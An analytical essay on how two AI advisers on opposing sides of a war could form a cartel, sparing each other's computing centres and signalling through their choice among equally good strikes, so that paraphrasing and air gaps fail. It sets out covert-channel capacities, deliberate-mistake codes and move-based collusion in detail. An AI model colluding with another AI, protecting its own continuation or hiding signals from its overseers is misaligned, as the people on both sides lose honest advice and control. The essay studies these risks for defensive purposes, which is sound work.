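# Why paraphrasing and air-gapping fail when opposing AIs must respond to each other's moves

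## The setting and the two defences

Armies, companies and governments increasingly take advice from AI systems, and their rivals do the same. Methods for checking an AI's real goals are still imperfect. Each side therefore has to fear that its own AI will serve it badly, and that the two AIs will reach an understanding to spare or favour each other at the expense of the people on both sides. Such an understanding is a cartel, by analogy with firms that pose as competitors while agreeing not to compete.

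The members of a cartel have to coordinate, and two defences try to prevent this. Paraphrasing rewrites an AI's message to change its wording but keep its meaning. Air-gapping removes any communication link between two systems. Neither defence applies to the moves the AIs make against each other, which each AI must see in order to respond.

### Two states at war

Suppose two states, North and South, are at war. Each has an AI that reads the day's reports every evening and proposes which bridge, depot or radar station to strike the next day, at what hour and with which weapon. Officers approve most of the proposals and the army carries them out. Neither state fully trusts its own AI, but each keeps using it because the enemy has one too.

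Most of what the example describes already exists. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes tools that turn large volumes of data into recommendations for military decision-makers. In the American campaign against Iran, the Maven Smart System recommended targets and the weapons to use on them, and a human made the final decision, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026). Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists both Russia and Ukraine among the states that have built AI into their operations, so at least one war already has AI on both sides. None of these accounts describes an understanding between opposing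 systems, so that part of the example is conjecture.

In one possible cartel, both AIs run in large computing centres and have come to value staying switched on and keeping their authority over operations. North's AI never proposes a strike on the power lines that feed South's computing centre, and South's AI does the same for North's. Each proposal is defensible on its own, since there is always another target worth hitting. But North loses a strike that might have shortened the war, and its soldiers die in second-best operations. The same happens to South. Both sides also lose a true picture of the war, because each takes its AI's pattern of proposals for honest advice. Restraint alone does not make a cartel, since people on both sides gain if both armies leave hospitals alone.

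Two works of fiction develop this idea. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, an American and a Chinese AI with different aims agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own military that the enemy is building terrifying weapons, both countries arm, and the peace deal that follows is really a compromise between the two AIs. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an American AI lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and the copy and its Chinese counterpart then merge so that neither can betray the other. The stories are not evidence of how likely such a bargain is, but they do show what their writers thought it would require. In both stories, the AIs can talk to each other.

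Some people have hoped that rivalry between AIs would protect humans. They reason that if two systems have different aims, their makers can put them in situations where each gains by working against the other. The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this hope and argues that the AIs would side with each other instead. The outcome depends largely on whether the AIs can make a bargain and hold each other to it.

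### Scrubbing the words

Enemies still exchange text, such as ceasefire terms, lists of prisoners and complaints about violations. If the two AIs draft these documents, they could hide messages to each other inside innocent text, a practice known as steganography. In the classic example, which Gustavus Simmons described in 1984, two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads.

Ordinary language can hide a message because there are many ways to say roughly the same thing. The 2022 forum post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* gives the example of a hungry speaker, who could say "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling", "I could use a snack" or "It's time for lunch". If two parties have numbered those sentences beforehand, one can send the other a number from one to four by choosing which sentence to say.

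The unit for measuring this is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among four equally likely sentences carries two bits, because two such questions are enough to identify the sentence. In general, a choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits. A channel's capacity is the most bits it can reliably carry per use, where a use might be a kilobyte of text or a move in a war.

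Paraphrasing targets this capacity. If a trusted program rewrites "My stomach is grumbling" in its own words, the sentence still conveys hunger but no longer carries the hidden number. The idea goes back at least to a comment under that 2022 post, which proposed training a model to rewrite text while preserving its meaning. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) tested it systematically.

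In their experiments, an encoder answered a user's question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rewrote the answer, and a decoder then tried to recover the string. In some simple schemes, the encoder opened with one of 16 stock sentences (four bits) or stated an age between 0 and 63 (six bits). Other schemes encoded 30 bits in invented names and acronyms. The researchers converted the rate of perfect recovery into a capacity, so a 30-bit message recovered perfectly one time in twenty would count as about 1.2 bits. Several schemes hid multiple bits in an answer without visibly making it worse. After paraphrasing, almost all fell below two bits per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte.

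That is a strong result, but a page of about three kilobytes could still carry up to nine hidden bits, enough to pick one item from a list of 512. Rewriting also lowered quality by 8% on a set of general instructions, though by very little on mathematics problems. The rewriter has to be weak enough to trust, so it will sometimes fail to understand what it rewrites. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of an acronym that the paraphraser leaves alone because it cannot tell whether the acronym is real. They also built the hiding schemes themselves, using models from 2023, and acknowledge that a more capable AI might find better ones.

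Later work has tried to catch hidden messages as well as destroy them. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that hidden content can look entirely normal, so a search for odd wording will miss it. They compare how much a message improves its intended receiver's decisions with how much it helps a trusted system of similar ability that lacks the code. A large gap suggests that the message contains hidden information. This method is hard for North to use because the intended receiver is South's AI, which North cannot test.

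### Cutting the wires

An air gap is a blunter defence. North's AI runs on a network with no connection to South's, so no message, shared file or remote login can pass between them. This completely blocks ordinary communication, even in a clever code, and nobody has to understand what the AIs might have said. One ending of *AI 2027* includes a partial version: the company locks the memory that half a million copies of its AI share, the copies fall back on written English, and they can no longer coordinate easily. An air gap must also stop copies of an AI from being moved across it. The theft in the AI Futures Project scenario defeats the gap by carrying one AI into the other's building.

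Air-gapping cuts the link between North and South wherever they don't need to exchange text. Where they do, people carry the documents across and a paraphraser rewrites them on the way.

Lampson (1973) described the limits of isolation in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. In his example, a customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. A careful system can block obvious leaks through files and messages, but Lampson also listed subtler ones. The owner must receive a bill for the program's services, and the amount can encode a few bits or tens of bits of information, even when the form of the bill is tightly restricted. The program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which changes the machine's speed, and a second program on the same machine can read those changes as a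 message.

Lampson coined the term "covert channel" for paths of this last kind, which nobody intended to carry information. He classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel because the owner was supposed to receive it. Later writers drew these lines differently but kept the basic idea that anything one party can influence and another can observe may carry a message.

Noise does not close such a channel. Other programs also slow the machine down, so the observer will sometimes misread the signal. If the sender transmits one bit at a time and the observer gets one in ten wrong, the capacity drops from 1 bit per signal to about 0.53, and the two can still get a message through intact by repeating and cross-checking. The capacity reaches zero only when the observer is wrong half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. Lampson made the same point in general terms when he wrote that the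 effect on the machine can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is not zero.

The note's rule of total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, would stop every leak. Lampson judged it quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The alternative was to let the customer dictate everything the program feeds into these channels, including the size of the bill. Enforcing that could take considerable resources, so a customer willing to accept some leakage could settle for limiting the channels' capacity.

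### Keeping a bargain between enemies

A channel is little help to a cartel if its members would cheat at the first opportunity. Game theory has a few terms for this problem, and the power lines can illustrate them.

Each day, each AI either spares the other's power lines or proposes to strike them. Engineers repair any damage overnight. The points below measure what the AIs privately value, not their states' interests. If both spare, each gets 3 points; if both strike, each gets 1. If only one strikes, it gets 5, because its commanders reward the success with more authority, and the other gets 0. Two AIs that met only once would have no bargain, because on a single day striking earns more whatever the other AI does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0).

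A war lasts many days, so it is a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again and can base each move on what happened before. A strike on the power lines is now a deviation, a move that breaks the cartel's bargain for a private gain. Suppose the other AI responds with punishment, striking every day for the rest of the war, and the deviator can do no better than strike back. The deviator gains 2 points once, then loses 2 points on every later day. If *p* is the chance that the war continues for another day, the expected number of later days is *p*/(1 − *p*), so the deviator expects no net gain once *p* is at least one half. If both AIs expect a long war, the bargain can hold even if they don't trust each other and nobody enforces it.

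Collusion requires monitoring, which here means that each cartel member checks whether the other has kept the bargain. (Checking by humans is called oversight.) If a storm brings down the power lines and South's AI mistakes the damage for a strike, it will punish an AI that did nothing. If South's AI blames every outage on the weather, North's AI can cheat without being punished.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a laboratory version of such a contest, with three AI models leading rival nuclear states through 21 games and 329 turns. Both players chose their moves at the same time and remembered what the rival had done. Payne likens this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a game like the one above. The software occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one. Only the affected player knew it was an accident, so the rival faced the storm problem.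 No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. This is only mildly reassuring about cartels, because each model's job was to lead its state and nothing in the design gave two opposing models a common interest.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a related experiment in which both players gain from restraint but each is tempted to strike first. War often broke out early. When the models could communicate, their reasoning shifted toward signalling, reciprocity and maintaining trust. This gives some support to the two defences, since they take away messages, one of the things that helps the models reach a bargain.

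### Three kinds of collusion

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of cartel by how their members coordinate.

In explicit collusion, the AIs discuss their strategy openly. North's AI might write into a draft ceasefire that it will leave the power lines alone if South's AI does the same. This kind is the easiest to catch because somebody only has to read the draft. According to the framework, however, developers who train an AI against the alarms that such talk sets off may teach it to collude in less visible ways.

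In tacit collusion, the two AIs exchange no messages, but each watches what the other does and adapts until they settle into a pattern that suits both. North's AI may notice that the other side answered every strike on the power lines with one of its own and did not strike in weeks when North held back, much as pricing agents can learn that rivals match every price cut.

The remaining kind is hidden-signal collusion, which Reid and colleagues call steganographic. Here the AIs do communicate, but through signals that escape detection. The signals may be in the choice of words, the topics a message dwells on, or actions such as the size or timing of a bid.

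The framework mainly addresses markets, where the organisations that deploy colluding agents usually profit at their customers' expense. In the war, the deployers are the victims, so North and South both have good reason to look for a cartel. That should make the problem easier, but several of the framework's remedies rely on a common authority, such as a marketplace operator that watches all the agents together and suspends those whose prices move in step. Two states at war have no such authority, and neither will show the other its AI's records.

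An air gap and an attentive reader deal with open bargaining between the two AIs, and a paraphraser removes most of what either could hide in its wording. Each AI can still act alone on its own side of the front, and each must still respond to the other's moves.

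## Why a move cannot be reworded

Even if both defences work perfectly, one AI can still inform the other by what it does. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An AI is useful in a contest only if its moves depend on the rival's moves.
2. Each AI therefore observes the other's moves, or at least their effects.
3. At many points several moves are about equally good, so the AI is free to choose among them.
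4. A paraphraser keeps a message's meaning and changes its form. A move's effect is its meaning, so changing the move changes what happens.

If these conditions hold, North's AI can choose which of two equally useful bridges to shell, South's AI learns which one fell, and the choice can carry a message. The action channel is the information that one AI can pass to another through its choice of moves. An air gap doesn't close this channel because shells still cross the front when data doesn't, and a paraphraser doesn't close it because rewording messages doesn't change which bridge fell.

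Lampson judged total isolation impractical for a computer program. In a contest, an isolated AI could not affect the other side, which is the purpose of playing. Online games have the same problem. *Detecting covert channels in FPS online games* (Zander, 2017) discusses a channel that earlier researchers had hidden in the traffic of a multiplayer shooting game. The channel carries few bits, but it is practically impossible to eliminate without blocking the game traffic.

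### The need to respond

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made the military case for the first premise in *On War*, where he wrote that war is a collision of two hostile bodies and never "the action of a living power upon an inanimate mass". Each side reacts to the other, which upsets any regular plan. If North's AI planned a year of strikes in advance and never looked at the results, it would keep proposing strikes on bridges that South had stopped using.

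In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player can ignore the rival by adopting a minimax strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option at random a third of the time. No opponent can then expect to do better than break even. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a minimax player need not communicate with the opponent or even know who the opponent is. An AI in such a contest could do its job without any information about its rival.

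Few contests of interest are so simple. Even in chess, which is zero-sum, a minimax strategy consists of replies to the opponent's moves, so a player can ignore the opponent's name and habits but has to see the board. Wars, markets and negotiations are not zero-sum, since both sides can lose. Schelling imagined a version of chess that also rewards players for the pieces they have left at the end of the game. Both players would then want to limit captures, and each would have to work out what the other intended.

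North could instead delay what its AI sees, say by giving it reports once a week. A message in Monday's strike would then reach the AI on Sunday. This would slow the exchange of replies but leave the message intact, and North would respond more slowly to real threats.

In theory, two agents can coordinate even if one sees the other's moves only after they happen. *Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control* (Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch, 2015) studies this case for agents with no channel for messages. In its example, two radio transmitters interfere with each other, and only one knows which of them will have better conditions in the next period. It signals this to the other by transmitting at high or low power now. The transmitters share a goal and engineers supply the code, so the example gives little evidence about whether rivals would find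 one.

A delay closes the channel only if it lasts longer than the contest. In a single sealed-bid auction among strangers, every bidder commits before seeing any other bid, so the first premise fails. In a war that lasts many days, each side can see and respond to the other's moves, so the premise holds.

### What each AI can see

The obvious objection to the second premise is the fog of war. Clausewitz wrote that commanders must plan in a kind of twilight, which makes things look larger and stranger than they are. South's AI may not know what North's AI proposed, what the officers changed or where the gunners missed.

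Yet Clausewitz also thought that the effect of a measure on the enemy was the most distinct information that action provides. South may be unsure how many reserves North has, but it knows which of its own bridges have fallen. A state's clearest information is usually about the strikes that hit it, and those are the moves that the enemy's AI proposes.

Armies can also see more of each other's movements than they used to. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a band roughly 10 to 20 miles wide on either side of the front, where both armies keep drones overhead. A soldier who puts his head out of a foxhole can draw an attack, and thermal cameras make movement at night even more dangerous. Neither army can easily assemble a large ground force there without the other noticing.

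Whatever uncertainty remains acts as noise, and noise no more closes this channel than it closed Lampson's. Larrousse and colleagues proved a version of this for coordination through actions. Let *X*₀ be a fact that the second agent cannot know in advance, *X*₁ the first agent's action, *Y* the second agent's blurred view of that action, and *X*₂ the second agent's own action. Mutual information, written *I*(*A*;*B*), is the number of bits that seeing *B* reveals about *A*. Any coordination that the agents can achieve must satisfy

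*I*(*X*₀;*X*₂) ≤ *I*(*X*₁;*Y* | *X*₀,*X*₂).

The left side measures how closely the second agent's actions can follow the fact. The right side measures how much the second agent's view reveals about the first agent's action beyond what the fact and the second agent's own action imply. The limit stays above zero as long as the first agent has some free choice and the view depends on that choice.

North can also deliberately withhold details from its own AI. The daily report might name the bridge that South hit but leave out the minute of the strike and the type of shell. If the AI doesn't need those details, removing them closes part of the channel without weakening North's defence. But the type of shell may help to locate South's guns, in which case leaving it out does weaken the defence. Filtering can therefore narrow the channel only to the details that a good response requires.

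### The freedom to choose

The third premise concerns near-equal moves, which are so close in value that the AI's side loses almost nothing by choosing any of them. A chess program can score every available move in hundredths of a pawn, so we can measure how common near-equal moves are in chess. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) shows two positions from one game. In one, the three best moves score +0.37, +0.37 and +0.35 pawns, so the player can pick any of them. In the other, the best move scores +2.96 and the next best −4.11.

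The natural objection is that some positions have one clearly best move, and if everyone can see that a move is forced, making it tells the rival nothing new. Such positions are not rare. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which examined chess positions whose correct result is known, reports two common types: positions with a single correct move, and positions where every move but one is correct.

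Forced moves interrupt signalling between players but don't prevent it. Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, found that play alternates between quiet stretches, in which the two best moves are almost equivalent, and volatile ones, in which finding the best move is critical. The gap between the two best moves was typically about 0.1 pawns, but it reached 0.77 at one point in a 2023 world championship game. Two players who wanted to signal could do so only in the quiet stretches, since both can see the board and tell which kind of position they are in. Barthelemy also found that the gaps facing White and Black are strongly correlated, so both players tend to have a free choice at about the same time.

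Chacoma and Billoni found that decisive positions become more common as a game goes on, which leaves players with fewer free choices. War may be similar, with many acceptable targets in a stalemate and few during a breakthrough.

How free a choice looks also depends on who is judging it. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a study of a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, models a player who cannot reliably perceive differences between moves that fall below a threshold. The choice is close to a coin toss when the gap between the two best moves is far below that threshold, and the best move is obvious when the gap is far above it. The same applies to the officer who checks the AI's proposals. An officer who cannot tell which of two targets is better has no grounds for objecting to either, and this will happen more often the weaker the officer's judgement is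 compared with the AI's.

Even with better judgement, some moves would still be equally good. Chacoma and Billoni point out that a perfect chess program would need only three scores: White wins, Black wins or a draw. Two moves that preserve a win would then be exactly equal. War has no agreed score, so we cannot infer from chess how often an army faces near-equal moves, but the lack of a score probably widens the range of proposals an officer will accept.

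Even when one move is clearly best, an AI could send a signal by proposing a worse one and accepting the loss to its side. The third premise therefore mainly determines how much using the channel hurts the AI's side and how hard the channel is to notice.

### Form and effect

Paraphrasing can hide which sentence a speaker used to say they were hungry, but a faithful paraphrase preserves their choice to mention hunger rather than tiredness. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026), building on a 2024 result by Motwani and colleagues, gives *H*(*M* | *X*) as an upper bound on the hidden information that survives a paraphrase. This is the average number of bits needed to identify the message's meaning, *M*, for someone who already knows the context, *X*. *Hand and Brain*, a 2026 workshop paper by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues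 at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that paraphrasing does not remove signals carried by a model's choice of action.

North can standardise the details of a move that don't affect its meaning, such as the layout of the order or the exact second at which the AI submits it. That leaves only which target to strike, when and with what. Changing any of these would change the move's meaning, so a program that preserves the meaning can't alter them.

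*Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games* (Murdoch and Zieliński, 2004) describes a contest in which entrants submitted programs to play a version of Connect-4, where players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. Each program received only the number of its opponent's move, so there was no wording to rewrite and no other link between the programs to cut. The researchers' group entered 30 programs, which recognised one another by their choices among equally good moves. Most then lost on purpose to a favoured few. If outsiders chose among those moves at random, the risk of mistaking one for an ally was at most about 1 in 960. The two most favoured programs finished the league with 142 points each, against 99 for the best outsider, and the group won the contest.

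The most serious objection to the fourth premise comes from the third premise. If two bridges are about equally worth striking, a trusted program could swap one for the other, just as a paraphraser swaps one sentence for another.

Moves that lead to the same position are true synonyms, but the rival cannot tell them apart by their results, so the choice between them carries no message and swapping them removes nothing. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) treats all such moves as one action when it counts the bits that players can send each other through their moves in games where both see everything.

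The two bridges are equal only in their value to North. If the program swaps them, a different bridge falls, South's troops take a different road and the AIs face different choices the next day. Schelling made the general point that moves, unlike words, typically leave the game "irreversibly different from what it was before". The swap destroys the message, but it also slightly changes the war North has to fight. The program also needs military judgement to know which bridges are equally valuable, whereas a paraphraser needs only to understand language. North may still decide that the swap is worthwhile, so the fourth premise rules out only a remedy that leaves the war unchanged.

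North cannot hide the choice behind a strike while the effect is visible. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposes a cooperative card game as a test for AI, distinguishes an action's effect from the choice to take it. Players of the game learn from both. In the war, the fallen bridge shows South's engineers what to repair, but South's AI may focus more on why North's AI chose that bridge and left the other standing. Anyone who can see which bridge fell can also see which one was spared.

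### A price, a strike and an offer

The premises are more secure in some contests than in others. Suppose two airlines let AIs set their fares. Each AI must respond to the other's fares, which anyone can look up. A fare of $199.40 earns about as much as one of $199.70, so each AI has many nearly equal moves. The weak premise here is that changing a move changes what happens. The last digits of a fare barely affect the outcome, so an airline could remove them at little cost by rounding every fare to the nearest ten dollars. But the AI could still choose which routes to discount and on which days.

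Rounding does not work for artillery, because a shell that lands a kilometre away destroys something else. But shells scatter, so South's AI can't tell from a crater exactly where the gunner aimed. Human officers also choose targets, and South's AI cannot easily tell their choices from those of North's AI. It may therefore learn almost nothing from a single strike, but it can learn more from a long series. If fifty strikes land around the power lines and none hits them, bad aim is an unlikely explanation.

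In a negotiation, each side addresses its offers to the other, so observing them is no problem. A paraphraser can reword the covering letter, but it cannot change the terms without changing the deal. However, an AI that drafts offers has fewer free choices, because people may read two offers very differently even when both are worth the same on paper. For example, North may value a package with three villages the same as one with the return of 200 prisoners, yet the two may look very different to people on both sides. In Schelling's example, a bargainer who has long demanded 50 per cent is unlikely to compromise at 47, because such a small concession may look like a sign of collapse. There are also far fewer offers than shells, and ministers read each offer closely, so an odd one is more likely to raise questions.

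### Opportunity, intent and skill

The four premises establish that two opposing AIs have an opportunity to communicate, but not that they want to or are able to.

Moves carry information even when nobody intends it. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) adopts a definition of implicit communication that covers information inherent in behaviour that nobody deliberately communicates. If North shells fewer depots in March, South's AI may infer, without any cartel, that North is short of ammunition. Any competent opponent would learn from North's strikes, so an investigator who finds that South's AI does so has not shown that a cartel exists.

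Deliberate signalling also takes skill, because both AIs must interpret a choice the same way. The Connect-4 programs could do this because their designers had settled the code beforehand. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) describes agents trained to cooperate on tasks such as bidding in contract bridge, with an extra reward for actions that made a partner's beliefs about the agent's private information more accurate. Those agents shared a goal, and their developers wanted them to communicate. North's and South's developers want to prevent communication, so their AIs would have to get a shared code some other way.

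People can sometimes communicate through their moves alone. Schelling describes a game in which two players silently place chips on a map of the United States, five at a time. Each values the states differently and knows little about the other's values. In preliminary experiments, players still made proposals, retaliated, and conveyed threats and promises through the pattern of their moves.

Moves are clumsier than speech, but they can be more convincing. Schelling wrote that they have "an evidential quality that mere speech has not". Others may not believe a player who says a region is important until the player sacrifices something to defend it. The same holds for two AIs that have no reason to trust each other. If North's AI passes up a strike on the power lines, even though its commanders would have rewarded it for striking, South's AI has better evidence of restraint than any promise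 in a letter could give.

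## How much information a move can carry, and at what cost

The formula for hidden messages in text also applies to moves. A free choice among *k* near-equal moves can carry up to log₂ *k* bits. North's AI can send 1 bit by choosing between two equally useful bridges, and 3 bits by choosing among eight near-equal targets. With a thousand near-equal combinations of target, hour and weapon, it can send just under 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97).

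Doubling the number of options adds only one bit to what a move can carry, but the bits from successive moves add up. Ten choices between two bridges can carry as much information as one choice among 1,024 targets. Fifty strikes, each chosen from a list of eight, can carry 150 bits, or about 19 characters of ordinary computer text. A rule that shortens the list reduces how much each move can carry, but moves can still carry information as long as two near-equal options remain.

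The count is an upper limit because it assumes that the AI uses every option equally often. Suppose an honest adviser would propose the northern bridge nine times in ten. An AI that proposed each bridge half the time would stand out. The information in an uneven choice is its entropy, written *H*, which is the average number of bits needed to identify the outcome. For two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*,

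*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when *p* is one half, 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.9, and 0 bits when the AI always makes the same choice. So when *p* is 0.9, an AI that chooses each bridge as often as the honest adviser would can still hide almost half a bit in each choice.

The receiver must also know which moves the sender was choosing among. If North's AI picks the fifth target on its list of eight, and South's AI believes the list had seven entries in a different order, South's AI can't recover the message. This is a real obstacle in a war, because each AI values targets using information the other lacks.

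### Signalling by deliberate mistakes

Gossner, Hernández and Neyman studied what a player can communicate when signalling reduces payoffs. Their *Online Matching Pennies* (2003) analysed a game in which players can pass information only through their moves. Their *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (2006) treated limited and payoff-reducing communication more generally.

In the game, Alice and Bob guess the results of repeated tosses of a fair coin. They guess simultaneously before each toss and score a point only if both are right. Alice knows the whole sequence of results in advance, but Bob knows none of it. After each toss, both see the coin and each other's guess. They may agree on a plan before Alice learns the sequence, but after that they can communicate only through their guesses.

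If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob learns nothing from her, because her guess only matches the coin, which he sees anyway. He is right half the time, so they average half a point per toss. They can score higher only if Alice sometimes guesses wrong.

*Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information* (García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, 2013) describes a simple code. In odd-numbered rounds, Alice announces the result of the next toss instead of the current one. In the next round, Bob repeats her announcement and Alice also guesses correctly, so they score in every even-numbered round. In odd-numbered rounds, each is right half the time, so both are right, and they score, in a quarter of those rounds. Their average score per round is (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625.

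A better code, which Finch (2014), in *Online Matching Coins*, works through, divides the tosses into blocks of three. Bob makes the same guess throughout a block. He guesses the side that comes up most often in that block, which Alice has told him during the block before. In three blocks out of four, the coin shows that side twice and the other side once. Bob is going to be wrong about the odd toss, so they lose that point whatever Alice does, and she can use her guess to announce the majority side of the next block. Bob sees afterwards which toss was the odd one, so he knows which of her guesses to read. In the remaining quarter of blocks, all three tosses come up the same and Bob would be right every time. Alice then has to use her third guess for the announcement, which costs them a point half the time. The average score is

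¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × ½ × (⅔ + 1) = 17/24 ≈ 0.708.

Alice gives up nothing by sending most of her signals in this code, because her guess doesn't affect the result when Bob is about to be wrong. Similarly, North gives up little by shelling one of two equally useful bridges rather than the other.

More elaborate codes can bring the score as close as the players like to about 0.81, and Gossner and his colleagues proved that none can go higher. The limit is the value of *v* that solves

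*H*(*v*) + (1 − *v*) log₂ 3 = 1.

The equation comes from counting the information in what Bob sees. Each coin toss produces one bit. Bob knows the plan that determines Alice's guesses from the tosses, so her guesses add no information and the full record also contains one bit per round. In each round, either the coin and Alice both match Bob's guess, which scores a point, or only the coin matches, only Alice matches, or neither does. If they score in a fraction *v* of rounds, learning whether a round scores gives *H*(*v*) bits. In the rounds that don't score, learning which of the three failures occurred adds at most log₂ 3 bits. The average total per round must reach 1 bit, and it falls as the score rises above one half. At a score of 0.81, the two parts average 0.70 and 0.30 bits per round, which is just enough.

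This communication spoils surprisingly few rounds. At the optimum, the three kinds of failure are equally common, at about 6.3% of rounds each. Alice guesses wrong in two of them, but in one of those two Bob is also wrong, so her mistake makes no difference. She therefore spoils about one round in sixteen, while Bob guesses right 87% of the time instead of 50%.

Deliberate mistakes are efficient partly because their timing carries information. One bad move among ten can fall in any of ten places, so its position carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. One among a hundred carries 6.6 bits. Even if one target were clearly best every day of a war, an AI could send six bits by proposing one poor strike in a hundred. But its partner would have to recognise the poor strike as deliberate, and many other poor strikes would occur because gunners miss or officers overrule the AI.

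People score well below the theoretical limit in this game. García-Gallego and her colleagues had 180 students play it in pairs for 55 rounds. Pairs who could not talk beforehand averaged 26.2 points, slightly below the 27.5 they could expect without any signalling. Pairs who had three minutes to chat before Alice's counterpart learned the sequence averaged 31.9. The theoretical limit of 0.81 corresponds to about 45 points. *Efficient coordination in the lab* (2019), by the same researchers, showed that the code with blocks of three is the best for a game of this length, and it would earn about 39.

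A few pairs found the trick unaided. In each of two runs without chat, the informed player in five pairs made an apparently deliberate mistake and the partner tried to read it. These pairs averaged 31.6 points in one run and 27.6 in the other, more than any other group in the same run. With so few pairs, luck may explain much of the difference. In one of the sessions with chat, only two of the 30 pairs agreed to use mistakes as announcements.

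An AI could calculate a good code far more easily than a student can. But the 0.81 limit also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the code in advance and share every point, and rival AIs couldn't count on either.

### Moves that must also do their job

The coin game is a special case of a general problem. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, worked out what two players can achieve when one player's moves have to serve a purpose and carry information at the same time. Let *X* be a fact that Alice knows and Bob does not, *A* Alice's move and *B* Bob's move. Alice knows the whole series of facts in advance, and Bob acts only on the moves she has already made. Over a long series of moves, they can achieve a given pattern of play if and only if

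*H*(*A* | *X*, *B*) ≥ *I*(*X*; *B*).

Bob's moves can correlate with the hidden fact only as closely as the freedom left in Alice's move allows. The left side measures that freedom as the average number of bits that someone who already knew the fact and Bob's move would still need to identify Alice's. The limit that Larrousse and colleagues proved for blurred observation reduces to this condition when Bob sees Alice's moves perfectly.

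Suppose North sends a supply convoy along one of four roads each day, picked at random. North's AI knows the schedule months ahead and wants to help South's AI by signalling which road to attack. Without a signal, South's AI would pick the right road a quarter of the time. Picking the right road every day takes 2 bits a day, so North's AI needs four near-equal moves each day. If it has only two, it can send 1 bit a day. The obvious code would use that bit to narrow the choice to two roads, and South's AI would guess correctly half the time. A code spread over many days can raise that to about 81%. This is the same figure as in the coin game because both have one way to be right and three ways to be wrong, which gives the same equation.

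Bob does not need feedback on whether he read the signals correctly. Cuff and Zhao found that the best possible score in the coin game stays the same even if Bob never sees the coin and learns the score only at the end. The players need a different code, but it works equally well. Likewise, South's AI would not need to find out each evening which road the convoy had taken.

Cuff and Zhao also give an example from finance. High-speed trading systems make money through the precise timing of their trades. Suppose two of them coordinate to push prices in the same direction without using any channel an investigator would think to search. How much could they communicate through the timing of their trades without reducing their profits?

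Cuff and Zhao raise the question but give no number, though their condition shows what the answer depends on. If a trade earns the same in any of eight consecutive time slots, its timing can carry 3 bits, and a thousand such trades can carry 3,000. If each slot of delay loses money, the systems must give up profit to send messages, as Alice gives up points. The receiving system would also have to distinguish its partner's trades from everyone else's.

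### A hidden mark in chess moves

These results show what is possible with ideal codes and unlimited time. In *Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Kim, Fang and Sandholm (2026) ran a more practical test of whether strong chess programs can hide a statistical mark in their moves without playing worse. The mark is meant to help catch people who cheat with a program or copy it without a licence.

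To mark its moves, the chess program first scores every available move as it normally would. A second program then uses the position on the board to label a random-looking quarter of the moves green and the rest red. It adds half a centipawn to the score of each green move (a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn), subtracts a sixth of a centipawn from each red one, and plays the move with the highest adjusted score. A green move can therefore displace a better red one only if their original scores differ by less than two-thirds of a centipawn. If the chess program scores moves in whole centipawns, the mark only affects the choice between moves with equal scores.

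To detect the mark, an examiner recreates the labels and counts the green moves. A player who knows nothing about the labels will choose green in about 25 of 100 moves. The researchers suggest a threshold four standard deviations above that, or 43 green moves in 100. An unmarked player would reach it by chance about three times in 100,000.

The examiner does not need to know how the program scored its moves, because the labels cover all legal moves, not just the good ones. Two AIs could avoid mismatched lists in the same way. South's AI would need a shared rule for labelling every possible target, but it would not need to know which targets North's AI considered equal. However, the rules of chess define the legal moves exactly, and no such list of possible moves exists for a war.

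Kim and colleagues marked six leading chess programs and had each one play 100 games against an unmarked copy of itself. They measured the difference in strength in Elo, the standard chess rating scale, on which a player rated 100 points higher is expected to score about 64%. The marked programs ranged from 20.9 points weaker (±44.3) to 24.4 points stronger (±31.0), and all six differences were within the margin of error. Those margins could hide a small loss, so the experiment shows that the mark weakens play little, if at all.

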